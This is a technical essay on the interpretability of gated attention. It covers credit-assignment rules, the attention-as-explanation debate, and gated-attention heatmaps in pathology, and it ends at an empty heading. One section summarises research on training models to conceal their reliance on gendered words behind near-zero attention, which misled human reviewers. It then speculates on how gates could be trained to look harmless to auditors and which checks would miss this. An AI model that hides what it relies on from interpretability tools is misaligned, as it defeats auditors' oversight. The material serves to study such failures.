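### Some gates get little training

Low attention isn't the only thing that weakens a per-item gate's training signal. The signal is also weak when the gate is almost fully open or closed. In Yu and Ha's design, the signal that adjusts a gate's input z is

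0.95 × σ(z) × (1 − σ(z)) × attention weight × (value · error gradient)

The error gradient measures how the model's error would change if the layer's output changed. The factor σ(z) × (1 − σ(z)) is 0.25 when σ(z) is 0.5, 0.09 when it is 0.9 or 0.1, and about 0.01 when it is 0.99 or 0.01.

This effect multiplies with the effect of low attention. Yu and Ha start their gates at 0.95, where the sigmoid factor is 0.05. An item with an attention weight of 0.09 then gets a signal about 37 times weaker than an item with a weight of 0.665 and a half-open gate, other things being equal. A closed gate may also be left over from early training, because little signal remains to reopen it.

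An item's effective weight can't exceed its attention weight, so a poorly trained gate does little harm to predictions while the item's attention stays low. It can still mislead someone who looks only at a map of gate values, and it can affect predictions if a new input gives a similar item a lot of attention.

### How much credit should a gate get?

Relevance propagation methods assign credit for a prediction to the parts of the network and its input. They start with the score of the model's answer and work backwards, dividing the score among each layer's inputs so that the total stays the same. Where the network adds terms together, each term gets credit in proportion to its size.

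Products have no such natural division. If a gate of 0.9 and a signal of 2 produce 1.8, setting either one to zero removes the whole 1.8. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, compare several rules, including these:

| Rule | Gate's share | Signal's share |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0 | 1 |
| Half | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Proportional | z of gate / sum of both z | z of signal / sum of both z |

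Here z is the input to the gate's sigmoid or the signal's tanh. The proportional rule is unstable because the two inputs can nearly cancel. Inputs of 2.2 and −2 sum to only 0.2, so the gate gets 11 times the available credit and the signal gets −10 times that credit.

*Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017) introduced the signal-take-all rule, which gives the gate no credit. The gate's value still affects the result because it has already scaled the signal, so an item behind a nearly closed gate gets little credit at the next sum. Whatever opened the gate gets no credit for doing so. In the bridge example, the date passage would get credit for its content, but the word "When" would get none for opening the gate.

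Arras and colleagues argue that gates control the flow of information but are not information themselves. They also give a mathematical argument based on the nearest point where the product of gate and signal is zero. A sigmoid gate never reaches zero, so only the signal has to change for the product to be zero, and the signal gets all the credit. This is exact if the signal is linear and approximate for the tanh of an ordinary LSTM.

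Signal-take-all did well in their tests. They removed up to five words from each of 1,849 film-review sentences and checked how an LSTM's accuracy changed. Signal-take-all was among the best methods for choosing which words to remove, while the half and proportional rules did hardly better than chance. They then trained 50 LSTMs, each with a single memory cell, to add two numbers hidden in a sequence. With signal-take-all, the correlation between each number and the credit assigned to it was above 0.999. With the half rule, it was 0.29 for one number and 0.51 for the other.

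Their strongest counterexample is a simple game in which coins count only after the player has picked up a moneybag. An LSTM learned to predict the final reward by using the moneybag to open the input gate of a coin counter. Signal-take-all gave the moneybag no credit, while the half and proportional rules both detected it. Signal-take-all also did worse on the arithmetic task when the LSTM had more memory cells, possibly because the gates were then storing some of the numbers. So the assumption that gates carry no information of their own is sometimes false, as it was for the recurrent networks that used gates to compute attention.

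Results on newer architectures are mixed. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) compared the half rule with treating Mamba's output gate as a constant, which gives the gate no credit. On a faithfulness score based on masking the input, the half rule did better for both film reviews (1.978 against 1.577) and images (4.715 against 3.592). This result may not apply to sigmoid gates, because Mamba's gate multiplies a number by its own sigmoid, so its value can exceed 1 and carry information about size.

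*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defends the half rule because following the gradient through both branches would double the credit at every gated layer, making the total 1,024 times too large after ten layers. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) applies the same rule to Gemma-4, a Google language model, for the same reason. This is a good argument for making the shares add up to 1, but not for making them equal, since shares of 0 and 1 also add up to 1.

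Equal splitting has a further problem in attention, which multiplies three factors (attention weight, gate and value). *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the shares depend on the order of multiplication. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, computing 2 × 3 first gives the factors credits of 6, 6 and 12, while computing 3 × 4 first gives 12, 6 and 6. A scalar output gate would get half the credit if the layer applies it after summing the items, but a quarter if the layer applies the same gate to each value beforehand, even though the network computes the same function either way.

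The same dispute exists over attention weights. Treating them as constants is equivalent to signal-take-all, as Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. They tested how often the verb's subject was among the two tokens with the most credit when a model chose between a singular and a plural verb. For the smaller Llama 3 model, it was among them 69 per cent of the time with constant attention weights and 88 per cent with shared credit. For the smaller GPT-2 model, constant weights did slightly better, at 74 per cent compared with 71. They don't know why the model families differ.

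*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a more recent method, measures how much the gate and the signal change when the relevant input is masked. It runs the model with and without the mask, then divides the difference in their product between them. Suppose masking lowers a gate from 0.9 to 0.1 and its signal from 2 to 1, so that the product falls from 1.8 to 0.1. The gate's share is its change times the average signal, 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. The signal's share is its change times the average gate, 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The two shares add up to the whole drop of 1.7. A gate that stays the same in both runs gets no share of the difference.

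This handles the moneybag case sensibly, because removing the moneybag would close the gate. The method passes the gate's credit back to the input that opened it. Its scores can be negative, so they can also show opposition. On Qwen3.5-9B, which combines attention with gated recurrent layers, it found all the supporting facts for 96 per cent of 48 HotpotQA questions, compared with 58 per cent for an earlier method. But Liang and colleagues compared complete methods, so the improvement may not come from how the methods treat gates.

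A gate value alone doesn't show which content a gated layer passed on or what opened the gate. Signal-take-all seems reasonable for identifying the content, but it is the wrong rule for finding out what opened the gate.

### What a closed gate guarantees

A gate value near 0 is informative on its own, because a gate of 0.01 shrinks any signal to a hundredth of its size, however training arrived at that value. A value near 1 is much less informative, because an item with a gate of 0.99 still contributes almost nothing if its attention weight is 0.001.

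This guarantee holds only if the gate acts on the content itself, as value gates, per-item gates and attention-output gates do. Closing a score gate can raise the attention an item receives, and closing a forget gate erases earlier items but not the current one.

Whether a small gate blocks a signal also depends on the signal's size. A gate of 0.01 on a vector of length 300 still passes on a vector of length 3. With per-channel gates, a low average doesn't show that every channel is closed, since an average of 0.05 over 128 channels could mean that six are fully open. A normalisation step directly after the gate could cancel its effect. If gates shrink the head's whole output to a hundredth, dividing the result by its length gives the same vector as it would without the gates.

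A closed per-item gate blocks an item's content but not its effect on the other attention weights. Suppose the gate on the architect passage closes completely while the date passage keeps its gate of 0.9. The architect passage still takes 0.665 of the attention, which leaves the date passage with an effective weight of 0.22. Deleting the architect passage would triple that weight to 0.66.

The guarantee also covers only one head at one query position. Information from the same passage can still reach the answer through another head or layer, or through a nearby token whose representation already contains the date. One closed gate therefore can't show that the model ignored the passage.

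An attention-output gate very close to 0 supports a broader conclusion, because it blocks almost everything the head has read for that token. But at 0.116, the average in Qiu and colleagues' model, about a ninth of the head's output still gets through.

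## Do the arguments over attention as explanation apply to gates?

Most objections to treating attention weights as explanations also apply to gate values, and so do the best replies. The dispute began in 2019, mainly over small text classifiers. In a typical classifier of this kind, an LSTM processes the text in both directions and produces a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of the hidden states, which the model uses to predict a label.

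### The case against attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested two properties that attention should have if it explains predictions. Words with high attention should also be important by other measures, and different attention weights should lead to different predictions.

For the first test, they ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient (how strongly the prediction responds to a tiny change in the word) and by leave-one-out (how much the prediction changes without the word). They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Average agreement between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets. Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other much better.

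For the second test, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times. The prediction often hardly moved, even when one word had received most of the attention. For each text, they then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed a classifier's prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights were highest on "waste" and the alternative weights on "was", but the model's score was 0.01 both times. Hospital records that showed diabetes were an exception. A few words in these records reveal the diagnosis, and moving attention off them did change the prediction.

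Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked a less demanding question: whether attention correctly ranks the vectors that enter the attention layer. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others and checked whether the decision changed. In models that attend to whole sentences, 84 to 90 per cent of decisions stayed the same both when they removed the sentence with the highest weight and when they removed a random one. When only one of the two removals changed the decision, it was usually the removal of the highest-weighted sentence, so attention did carry some information.

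They also removed items one at a time, in order of either gradient or attention, until the decision changed. In every model that mixed context into the words before the attention layer, the gradient order changed the decision with fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did.

### The defence

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had given their search too much freedom by letting it choose new weights separately for each text. A real model computes the weights for all texts with the same parameters. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) adds that perhaps no input could make the model produce such weights, in which case they are weak evidence about its faithfulness.

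Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that an explanation need not be unique. A film review, for example, may contain several passages that each justify the same verdict, and pointing to one isn't wrong just because others exist. Jain and Wallace anticipated this reply, but they think a model should then highlight all the plausible reasons.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the models needed learned attention by retraining each one with equal weights on all words. On two news datasets, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. On the diabetes records it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. If a task doesn't need learned attention, it is unsurprising that shuffling the weights has little effect, and Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention is not an explanation in such cases.

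Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete adversarial models to imitate the original model's predictions while attending to different words. This worked to a considerable extent. On film reviews, an adversary with very different attention had an F1 score of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. But the adversary's weights were a poor guide to which individual words mattered. A simpler model that processes each word separately scored 0.700 with those weights, compared with 0.863 with equal weights and 0.905 with the original weights.

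This is good evidence that ordinary training makes attention pick out useful words, but weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the adversary did use its strange weights to reach its predictions. For other tasks, the adversary may not exist. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method failed to produce different attention weights on either question answering or judging whether one sentence follows from another.

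### Is attention itself sometimes just a gate?

In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019), Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues found the same divide between tasks. Retraining with equal attention weights lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on film reviews, but by 41.8 points when the model had to compare two sentences. They argue that attention over a single text is a gating unit, because the weights depend only on that text and the formula matches a gated linear unit with a softmax in place of the sigmoid. They conclude that such weights don't reflect the reasoning behind a prediction.

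Taken literally, that would rule out gates as reasons by definition, but the argument doesn't establish this. A value computed from one text alone can still control what the model uses. Film reviews usually contain many clues to the verdict, which is enough to explain why making the weights equal has little effect. Shuffling BERT's attention weights also substantially reduced performance on single texts.

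Their distinction is still useful for comparing gates. A value gate depends only on the item, like the attention they criticise. Their objection wouldn't apply to a per-item gate, which also depends on the query, like attention in question answering.

### Hidden attention, vector length and wrong focus

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to hide what they use. They chose a set of "impermissible" words and added a penalty to the training objective:

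penalty = −λ log(1 − total attention on impermissible words)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. One task was to identify the gender of the person in a biography, and the correct label depended only on the pronouns. Ordinary BERT was 100 per cent accurate, and at least one head gave the pronouns nearly all its attention. With the penalty, no head gave them more than about 0.001 per cent on average, but accuracy was still 99.9 per cent. Without access to the pronouns, accuracy was only 72.8 per cent.

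The manipulated weights also fooled people. Three graduate students looked at biographies highlighted by models that relied partly on gender to distinguish surgeons from physicians. With ordinary attention, the students judged that gender had influenced 66 per cent of the predictions. With manipulated attention, they judged that it had influenced none, and they trusted the highlights almost as much (2.67 out of 4, compared with 3.00).

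The models used at least two workarounds. An LSTM could copy the gender information into the hidden states of neighbouring words. When Pruthi and colleagues set its attention to the pronouns to exactly zero, it still got more than 99 per cent of the biographies right. A model without an LSTM couldn't copy the information this way. It instead made the pronouns' vectors longer to compensate for their tiny weights, and its accuracy fell to about 50 per cent when those weights were set to zero.

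Kobayashi and colleagues found that models trained in the ordinary way also use vector length to control how much each word contributes. In BERT, common words tend to have shorter transformed vectors than rare ones. A word's rarity had a rank correlation of 0.75 with its vector length, but only 0.06 with its attention weight. In a German–English translation model, multiplying attention weights by vector lengths matched source words to their translations more accurately than the weights alone. At the best layer, the error rate fell from 29.8 to 25.0 per cent. People made the reference alignments used to measure this error, so the improvement is in plausibility rather than faithfulness.

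Deception isn't necessary for attention to mislead. Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, built tasks in which only one of nine segments determines the label. They measured how often that segment got the highest attention, and describe three ways in which a model can be fully accurate but attend to the right segment only about 70 per cent of the time:

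- The attention network mistakes one class for background. The classifier still recognises that class because the resulting mixture looks different from the others.
- The attention network is too simple to separate relevant from irrelevant segments, and the classifier compensates for its errors.
- The classifier learns to read a nearly equal mixture of all segments before the attention network has learned where to look.

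They also tested a model on sets of nine photographs in which only one showed a car, a plane or a bird. The model classified 95.0 per cent of the sets correctly but attended most to the relevant photograph in only 79.8 per cent. Replacing the softmax with a function that can output exact zeros raised the 79.8 per cent to 91.4 per cent, while accuracy stayed about the same.

### Could other gate values give the same prediction?

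The arguments also apply to gates, but gates have less freedom than attention weights if the attention weights stay fixed. Suppose the answer in the bridge example depends only on the layer's second output channel, which carries dates. This channel has a value of 0.45 when the date passage's gate is 0.9 and the other two gates are 0.1. The architect passage contributes nothing to the channel, so its gate could take any value without changing the answer. The ferry timetable's gate could also rise to 1 without changing the answer if the date passage's gate fell to 0.73.

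The date passage's gate can't fall any further without changing the output, because the ferry timetable has an attention weight of only 0.09 and can't replace the rest of the date passage's contribution. Without gates, alternative attention weights have no such limit and can reproduce the output while giving the date passage no weight.

A search like Jain and Wallace's could therefore give a range for each gate, here 0.73 to 0.92 for the date passage and 0 to 1 for the other two. A narrow range would show that the prediction depends on that gate. A wide range is harder to interpret, because the gates for two passages with the same date could both have wide ranges even if the prediction depends on having at least one of those passages.

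Wiegreffe and Pinter's first objection applies here too, because the gate's own matrix might never produce the values that the search finds. The stronger test is to train a second model that makes the same predictions with different gates, but no one seems to have published such an experiment. It would need a way to measure how much the gates differ while ignoring trivial changes, such as halving all of a head's gates and doubling its output matrix.

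The reply that explanations need not be unique works at least as well for gates. If two passages give the same date, a softmax has to divide the attention between them, while two gates can both be 0.9. Gates could therefore highlight every sufficient reason, as Jain and Wallace ask. Training doesn't guarantee this, because once one passage is enough for the right answer, opening the gate on the other does little to reduce the loss.

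However, this reply supports only the claim that the date passage was one sufficient reason for the answer. The model might still have succeeded without that passage, using other gate values or another passage.

### Could training make gates look harmless?

Pruthi and colleagues' penalty could be adapted to gates with a small change, replacing the total attention on the impermissible words with the average gate value on those words. No one seems to have published an attempt, but hiding information behind low gates should be at least as easy as hiding it behind low attention. Vectors with larger norms could compensate for low gates, and so could higher attention weights if the gates are per-item. Lowering one gate also doesn't force another to rise, so the gate map wouldn't have to show suspiciously high values on other words.

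Measuring the length of the gated contribution, as Kobayashi and colleagues do for attention, would detect the longer vectors but not information that earlier layers had already moved to other words. A hard limit on vector length would have the same weakness.

These possibilities matter most if the developer has a reason to deceive an auditor. Ordinary training doesn't penalize open gates on gender words, and Pruthi and colleagues' results don't suggest that models hide their reliance on such words by default. But the results do show that a model can predict well and produce a reassuring map while relying heavily on words the map leaves out.

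Gates can also fail in the ways that Pandey and colleagues describe, sometimes more easily than attention. For example, a model with per-item gates might sort photographs into cars, planes and birds. Its gates open on cars and planes but stay closed on everything else, including birds, and the classifier outputs "bird" when the layer's output is almost zero. Every answer could be right even though the gates never open on a bird. Softmax attention couldn't fail this way without a sink.

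Forcing gates to be sparse might make this failure more likely. A penalty on open gates rewards the model for leaving one class unmarked, so the benefit that Pandey and colleagues got from sparser attention may not carry over to gates. The third failure they describe could also occur. If the classifier learns to work with gates close to their starting values, further training may change the gates very little.

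### What does a gate show once earlier layers have mixed the tokens?

A gate at one position shows how much of that position's vector passes through. After several layers, the vector may contain more information about other words than about its own, so the gate may not show how much the model uses the word at that position. This objection to attention weights applies equally to gates, and the attention experiments suggest that it is serious.

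When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately, average agreement between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. Serrano and Smith compared LSTM-like encoders with encoders that mix only nearby words and with models that have no encoder. They usually had to remove fewer items to change the decision when the model did less mixing. Without any mixing, attention ranked items about as well as gradients, or better.

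A closed gate on a date doesn't show that the model ignored the date. In an attention-output gate, the mixing of information across tokens affects both the signal being gated and the query token's state, which determines the gate.

Gates are easier to interpret where the architecture limits mixing between tokens. In the first layer, each vector still represents one token. A model can also encode passages or image patches separately before gating them, so that a closed gate blocks that passage or patch on that path. A gate on a whole passage still doesn't show which words in it mattered. Pruthi and colleagues similarly limited mixing in BERT by preventing impermissible and permissible words from attending to each other.

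### What replaces equal attention as a baseline?

Equal attention weights over n items must each be 1/n. Gates don't have to sum to 1, so several baselines are possible, and each removes something different. Fixing every gate at 1 removes gating altogether. Using one gate for all items removes selection between them but still lets the layer reduce its total output. Computing gates from the items alone removes the influence of the query.

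Yu and Ha ran all of these controls, and their study seems to be the closest published equivalent, for gates, of the 2019 tests of attention. The table shows results on HotpotQA for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and for FiD, a question-answering model. The score is 1 if a supporting item always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second.

| Gates | RoBERTa | FiD |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 0.9129 | 0.6565 |
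| Same for all items, dependent on the query | 0.9078 | 0.6588 |
| Dependent on the item only | – | 0.6583 |
| Query–item pairs shuffled | 0.9046 | – |
| Dependent on query and item | 0.9134 | 0.6574 |

RoBERTa did almost exactly as well with gates fixed at 1. Shuffling the pairs lowered its score by 0.0088, but this is weak evidence that the pairing matters, because the scores with shuffled pairs had a standard deviation of 0.0102 across only three seeds. In FiD, a gate that can't distinguish items did slightly better than the full gate. That comparison provides limited evidence about selection, because FiD's gates couldn't fall below 0.7.

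By Wiegreffe and Pinter's standard, these results count against using the gates to explain rankings on HotpotQA. The model ranked the evidence almost as well without the gates, even though they favour supporting sentences over distractors.

The same was true of many other tasks. In 18 of 32 combinations of datasets and models, learned gates did better than gates fixed at 1. They did worse in 12 and equally well in 2, and most differences were small. The clearest benefit came in CyGNet, which predicts missing parts of dated facts from past events. On one dataset, adding an attention path without gates lowered its score from 0.2195 to 0.2102, and learned gates brought it back to 0.2196. The gates prevented harm from the added path, but the original model did just as well without either.

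All these models were retrained, which tests whether the task requires the gates. Changing the gates in a trained model instead tests whether that model relies on them. The results can differ a lot. Vashishth and colleagues found that, on questions about news articles, equal attention weights lowered accuracy by 30.8 points with retraining and 55.9 points without it.

Fixing gates at 1 can be a poor baseline in a trained model. In Qiu and colleagues' large model, most output gates are nearly closed, so fixing them at 1 would make the signals several times larger than in training, and the model might fail for that reason alone. Replacing each gate with its average over many texts keeps the usual scale and removes only the variation. Shuffling gate values between items, or between texts for an output gate, also keeps their overall distribution.

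Recent experiments on large gated models have intervened on parts of the layer other than the gates. Wang corrupted the values before they reached the gates. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* kept the attention weights but shuffled the value vectors paired with them. In the gated model, this strengthened the sink-related pattern in the head outputs from 0.220 to 0.510 on the paper's alignment measure, presumably because sinks were then paired with values of ordinary length. The measurement was taken before the gate and did not include predictions, so it can't show whether the model's predictions depend on particular gate values. Shuffling the gates and measuring the change in predictions would test this more directly.

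## Do gated-attention heatmaps mark the evidence in medical images?

Heatmaps from gated attention often highlight a tumour when it is small and looks different from the tissue around it. They are less reliable on other tasks, and they can't show whether a highlighted area counted for or against the diagnosis. Medical images are useful for testing these heatmaps because pathologists can outline the tumour independently of the model.

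### From slide to heatmap

A scanned tissue slide can have billions of pixels, too many for a network to process at once. Software therefore separates the tissue from the empty glass and cuts the tissue into patches, typically 256 by 256 pixels. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *DTFD-MIL*, cut the roughly 400 lymph-node slides in CAMELYON16, a public collection, into 3.7 million patches, more than 9,000 per slide. Gated attention then gives each patch a weight, and the classifier receives only the weighted average of the patches.

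The heatmap colours each patch's position by its attention weight. It does not show the gate values, because the score gates act before the softmax. There are also too many gate values to draw, with at least 384 for every patch in one recent model. The usual objections to attention weights as explanations therefore apply directly to these heatmaps.

Dark areas of a heatmap can also matter. Suppose 100 of a slide's 10,000 patches get 0.5 per cent of the attention each, and the other 9,900 share the remaining half. Each of the 9,900 looks about 100 times fainter, but together they supply half of the weight in the average that the classifier receives. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) also notes that nonlinear steps in these networks can let patches with low attention contribute substantially.

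### How the heatmaps gained their reputation

In the standard form of multiple instance learning, a bag is positive if at least one of its items is positive. Ilse and colleagues argued that attention in a positive bag should be high on the positive items, which they call key instances. They first tested this on bags of handwritten digits, where a bag was positive if it contained a 9. In their example bag of 13 digits, the network highlighted every 9.

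They then used two sets of tissue images, 58 of breast cancer with 672 patches each and 100 of colon tissue. The colon patches were centred on cell nuclei that people had already marked, and a colon image was positive if it contained epithelial cells, the type in which colon cancer starts. Gating made little difference to accuracy, which was 75.5 per cent with gates and 74.5 per cent without on the breast images, and 89.8 per cent with gates and 90.4 per cent without on the colon images.

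Ilse and colleagues found that the heatmap for one colon image substantially matched the true positions of the epithelial cells, and concluded that attention weights can produce "a reliable heatmap". Their main evidence was a visual comparison of examples, although they could have used the labelled nuclei to score the heatmaps across all the images. On the breast images, a network that weighted all patches equally reached 74.1 per cent accuracy, almost as high as gated attention, so high accuracy there is little evidence that the attention found the cancer.

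Gated attention spread through pathology partly through CLAM, a method that Ming Lu and colleagues published in 2021. CLAM also trains a small patch classifier, using the patches with the most attention as positive examples and those with the least as negative ones. This can sharpen the attention pattern, but the labels come from the attention itself, so they add no independent information about where the tumour is. According to *Advances in Multiple Instance Learning for Whole Slide Image Analysis* (2024), a review, CLAM's high-attention regions match tumour features that pathologists know. This makes the maps plausible, but they may still not reflect how the model reaches its predictions.

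Researchers still read the maps as showing which regions are important. Chen and Xu (2026), in *Breast cancer recurrence risk prediction based on MIL*, adapted CLAM to classify patients' risk of recurrence as low, medium or high, using slides from 210 patients. The risk labels came from a 21-gene test, and the model predicted them correctly 76.2 per cent of the time. Chen and Xu write that its attention scores "represent the diagnostic importance of each region" and suggest that the maps could help pathologists verify predictions. For their interpretability analysis, they drew the maps but did not test whether the highlighted regions affect the prediction. Such maps are also difficult to check by eye, because pathologists cannot outline a gene score on a slide as they can a tumour.

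Chen and Xu also trained a second gated model and observed that its gates were more open in the first half of training and more selective later. They describe the gates as suppressing irrelevant regions, but closing a score gate can also raise a patch's attention.

### Accurate models with misleading attention

Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022), in *Is Attention Interpretation?*, measured how often attention misses the key items. They built artificial bags of 250 items from three kinds of data: random four-number vectors, handwritten digits, and protein measurements from single breast-tumour cells. Each kind had three versions, with different rules for what made a bag positive. In the simplest, a bag was positive if it contained items from group 1. In another, it had to contain items from both group 1 and group 2, and in the remaining version, items from exactly one of the two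 groups.

For each of the nine tasks, they chose the five model configurations with the best validation accuracy and trained each 100 times with different random seeds. They scored the attention by the probability that a randomly chosen key item gets more attention than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They counted a map as poor if it scored below about 0.65.

The last column of this table shows what happened when they averaged the attention of 20 models drawn from several configurations.

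| Data | A bag is positive if it contains | Mean score | Poor maps, single models | Poor maps, averages of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors | Group 1 | 0.75 | 5.3% | 0% |
| Vectors | Both groups | 0.59 | 69.3% | 15.3% |
| Vectors | Exactly one group | 0.72 | 42.3% | 0% |
| Digits | Group 1 | 0.80 | 1.3% | 0% |
| Digits | Both groups | 0.69 | 12.3% | 6.0% |
| Digits | Exactly one group | 0.84 | 11.3% | 0% |
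| Cells | Group 1 | 0.76 | 6.0% | 0% |
| Cells | Both groups | 0.75 | 10.0% | 0% |
| Cells | Exactly one group | 0.77 | 10.7% | 0% |

The scores for vectors look worse than they are because the groups overlap, so even an ideal scorer could reach only about 0.92 in the simplest vector task. But overlap can't explain why attention scores in that task differed by as much as 0.74 among the top models of one configuration, when every model from the five configurations reached 100 per cent validation accuracy.

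For digits with exactly one group, the most accurate models of a single configuration differed in score by as much as 0.83. At least one of them must have scored 0.17 or lower, so it usually gave key items less attention than irrelevant ones.

Choosing the most accurate model does not reliably avoid poor maps. Accuracy and attention scores had a moderate rank correlation in the two harder vector tasks (0.50 and 0.65), but one between −0.03 and 0.12 elsewhere.

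Averaging maps across models helped a lot, but it helped less when all 20 models shared one configuration. The share of poor maps then stayed at 5.3 per cent in the simplest vector task and fell only to 32 per cent in the vector task with both groups. Haab and colleagues suspect that averaging fails when the models disagree about which items matter. An averaged map also describes the group of models, so it may not accurately describe the one that makes the diagnosis.

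These models used the ungated form of Ilse and colleagues' attention, but gating can't rule out the same failures. If the matrix that determines the gates is zero, every gate is 0.5, and doubling the final coefficients gives exactly the scores of an ungated network. A gated network can therefore produce every misleading attention pattern that an ungated one can learn. The percentages in the table may not hold for gated models, since gates can change which of these patterns a model learns.

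The artificial bags also differ from many slides in their share of key items. In the simplest tasks, about half the items in a positive bag were key items, so a model could recognise the bag by averaging all the items almost equally. Many of the poor models did have nearly uniform attention over much of the data. A model can't find a tumour in a few of 9,000 patches that way.

### Evidence for and evidence against

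A high attention weight doesn't show which diagnosis a patch supports. If the classifier is linear, and ignoring any constant term, the slide's score for a diagnosis is

score = sum over patches of (attention weight of j × sⱼ)

where sⱼ is the score the slide would get if it contained only patch j. Two patches with equal weights but opposite values of s therefore have the same colour on the heatmap.

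*CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem with bags of digits in four classes: those with an 8, a 9, both, or neither. An 8 supports "8 only" and "both", and counts against "9 only" and "neither". They scored how well attention ranked the supporting and refuting digits, using the area under the precision–recall curve, where 100 is perfect.

| Method | Supporting digits | Average of supporting and refuting |
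|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 30.6 | 31.2 |
| Standard attention | 86.8 | 53.1 |
| Standard model, each digit tested alone | 87.9 | 87.7 |
| CAR-MIL | 86.8 | 89.7 |

The standard model classified the bags almost perfectly, with an AUC (the probability that the model ranks a positive case above a negative one) of 99.1%. Its attention scored the same as CAR-MIL's on supporting digits, so the gap between their averages, 53.1 for the standard model and 89.7 for CAR-MIL, comes entirely from refuting digits. The averages imply that standard attention scored about 19 on refuting digits, worse than random weights at about 32.

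That low score reflects the test as much as the model. Chraki and colleagues took low attention as the sign of refuting evidence, but a model has to read an 8 before it can count it against "9 only". For the third row, the researchers passed each digit through the standard model alone, and the outputs identified supporting and refuting digits almost as well as CAR-MIL did. The standard model had therefore learned which digits were supporting and which were refuting, but a single attention weight per digit couldn't show this.

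CAR-MIL adds a second set of attention weights that feeds the same classifier. Training keeps the two sets close together while pushing apart their predictions for the correct class. The second set therefore learns which small shift of attention would weaken the right answer, and that shift marks the refuting items.

Chraki and colleagues don't say whether their standard model used the gated or the ungated form. The difference matters little for refuting evidence, because both forms end in a softmax that gives each item one positive weight.

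In a separate test on tissue slides, the researchers removed patches in order of importance, 1 per cent at a time. The standard model's confidence didn't fall steadily as its most-attended patches were removed. This may be because some of those patches had counted against the diagnosis, so removing them made the model more confident. CAR-MIL's confidence did fall steadily, but its ranking used the difference between its two sets of attention weights, so the test compared two kinds of ranking as well as two models.

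In *xMIL*, Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024) describe a slide of a head and neck tumour that their model wrongly classified as negative for human papillomavirus (HPV). Their method found evidence for HPV at the tumour's border and stronger evidence against it inside the tumour. A pathologist then found a higher density of immune cells at the border, a known but not universal sign of HPV infection. The attention map did not separate these two areas or explain the negative prediction.

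### Maps that show direction

Hense and colleagues' method, xMIL-LRP, uses relevance propagation to divide the model's output among the patches. The patch scores can be negative, and they add up to the output. In tests on three artificial tasks and four sets of tissue slides, xMIL-LRP was consistently more faithful than earlier methods. Its advantage was largest for transformer models that predict biomarkers (biological properties, such as a mutation, that help guide treatment).

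Like the signal-take-all rule, the method treats attention weights as constants. An xMIL map can therefore show that the tumour border counted as evidence for HPV, but not why it got attention.

Javed, Juyal and colleagues changed the model so that each region's contribution can be calculated exactly. Their *Additive MIL* classifies each weighted patch and then adds up the results, whereas standard attention adds up the weighted patches and then classifies the total. They report similar predictive performance. With a linear classifier, the order makes no difference, so standard attention already allows the same exact split. Multiplying each weight by the patch's own score gives the contributions to map.

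Hense and colleagues point out that the additive design can't represent evidence that depends on a combination of patches. Chraki and colleagues tested the design on bags that were positive if they contained two consecutive digits from 0 to 4. Its AUC was 81.0, compared with 85.7 for standard attention and 94.1 for CAR-MIL. Its patch scores reached 67.6 for supporting and refuting digits together, compared with 84.6 for CAR-MIL. Exact contributions are faithful to the model by construction, but they will highlight the wrong items if the model has learned the wrong rule.

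### What lights up on a healthy slide

A slide without a tumour has no key instances, but the softmax still makes the attention weights sum to 100 per cent. Zhang and colleagues trained a standard model with gated attention on CAMELYON16 and compared heatmaps for parts of five slides. The attention maps for the healthy slides among them always contained strongly highlighted areas that looked like false positives.

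Part of this comes from how they drew the maps. Zhang and colleagues rescaled the weights on each slide with

colour value = (weight − lowest weight) / (highest weight − lowest weight)

as Ilse and colleagues had done. The patch with the most attention therefore always gets the value 1, even if it hardly differs from the rest. If the weights on a healthy slide ranged only from 0.00010 to 0.00012, the map would still run from the darkest colour to the brightest. Using one colour scale for all slides would help, although weights also shrink as the number of patches grows.

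Zhang and colleagues proposed a better map for the same model. It multiplies each patch's attention-weighted vector by the gradient of the score for each class, then turns the results into a probability of tumour. Judging by eye from the same five examples, they found that most of the false alarms on healthy slides disappeared and the highlights on tumours became more consistent.

Another of their experiments is more favourable to attention. They divided each slide's patches into smaller groups and passed one patch per group to a second model. The AUC on CAMELYON16 was 94.5 when they chose the patch with the most attention and 90.7 when they chose the one with the highest tumour probability. Attention seems good at finding patches that are useful for the decision, and some of those may be useful because they look healthy.

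### When the maps work

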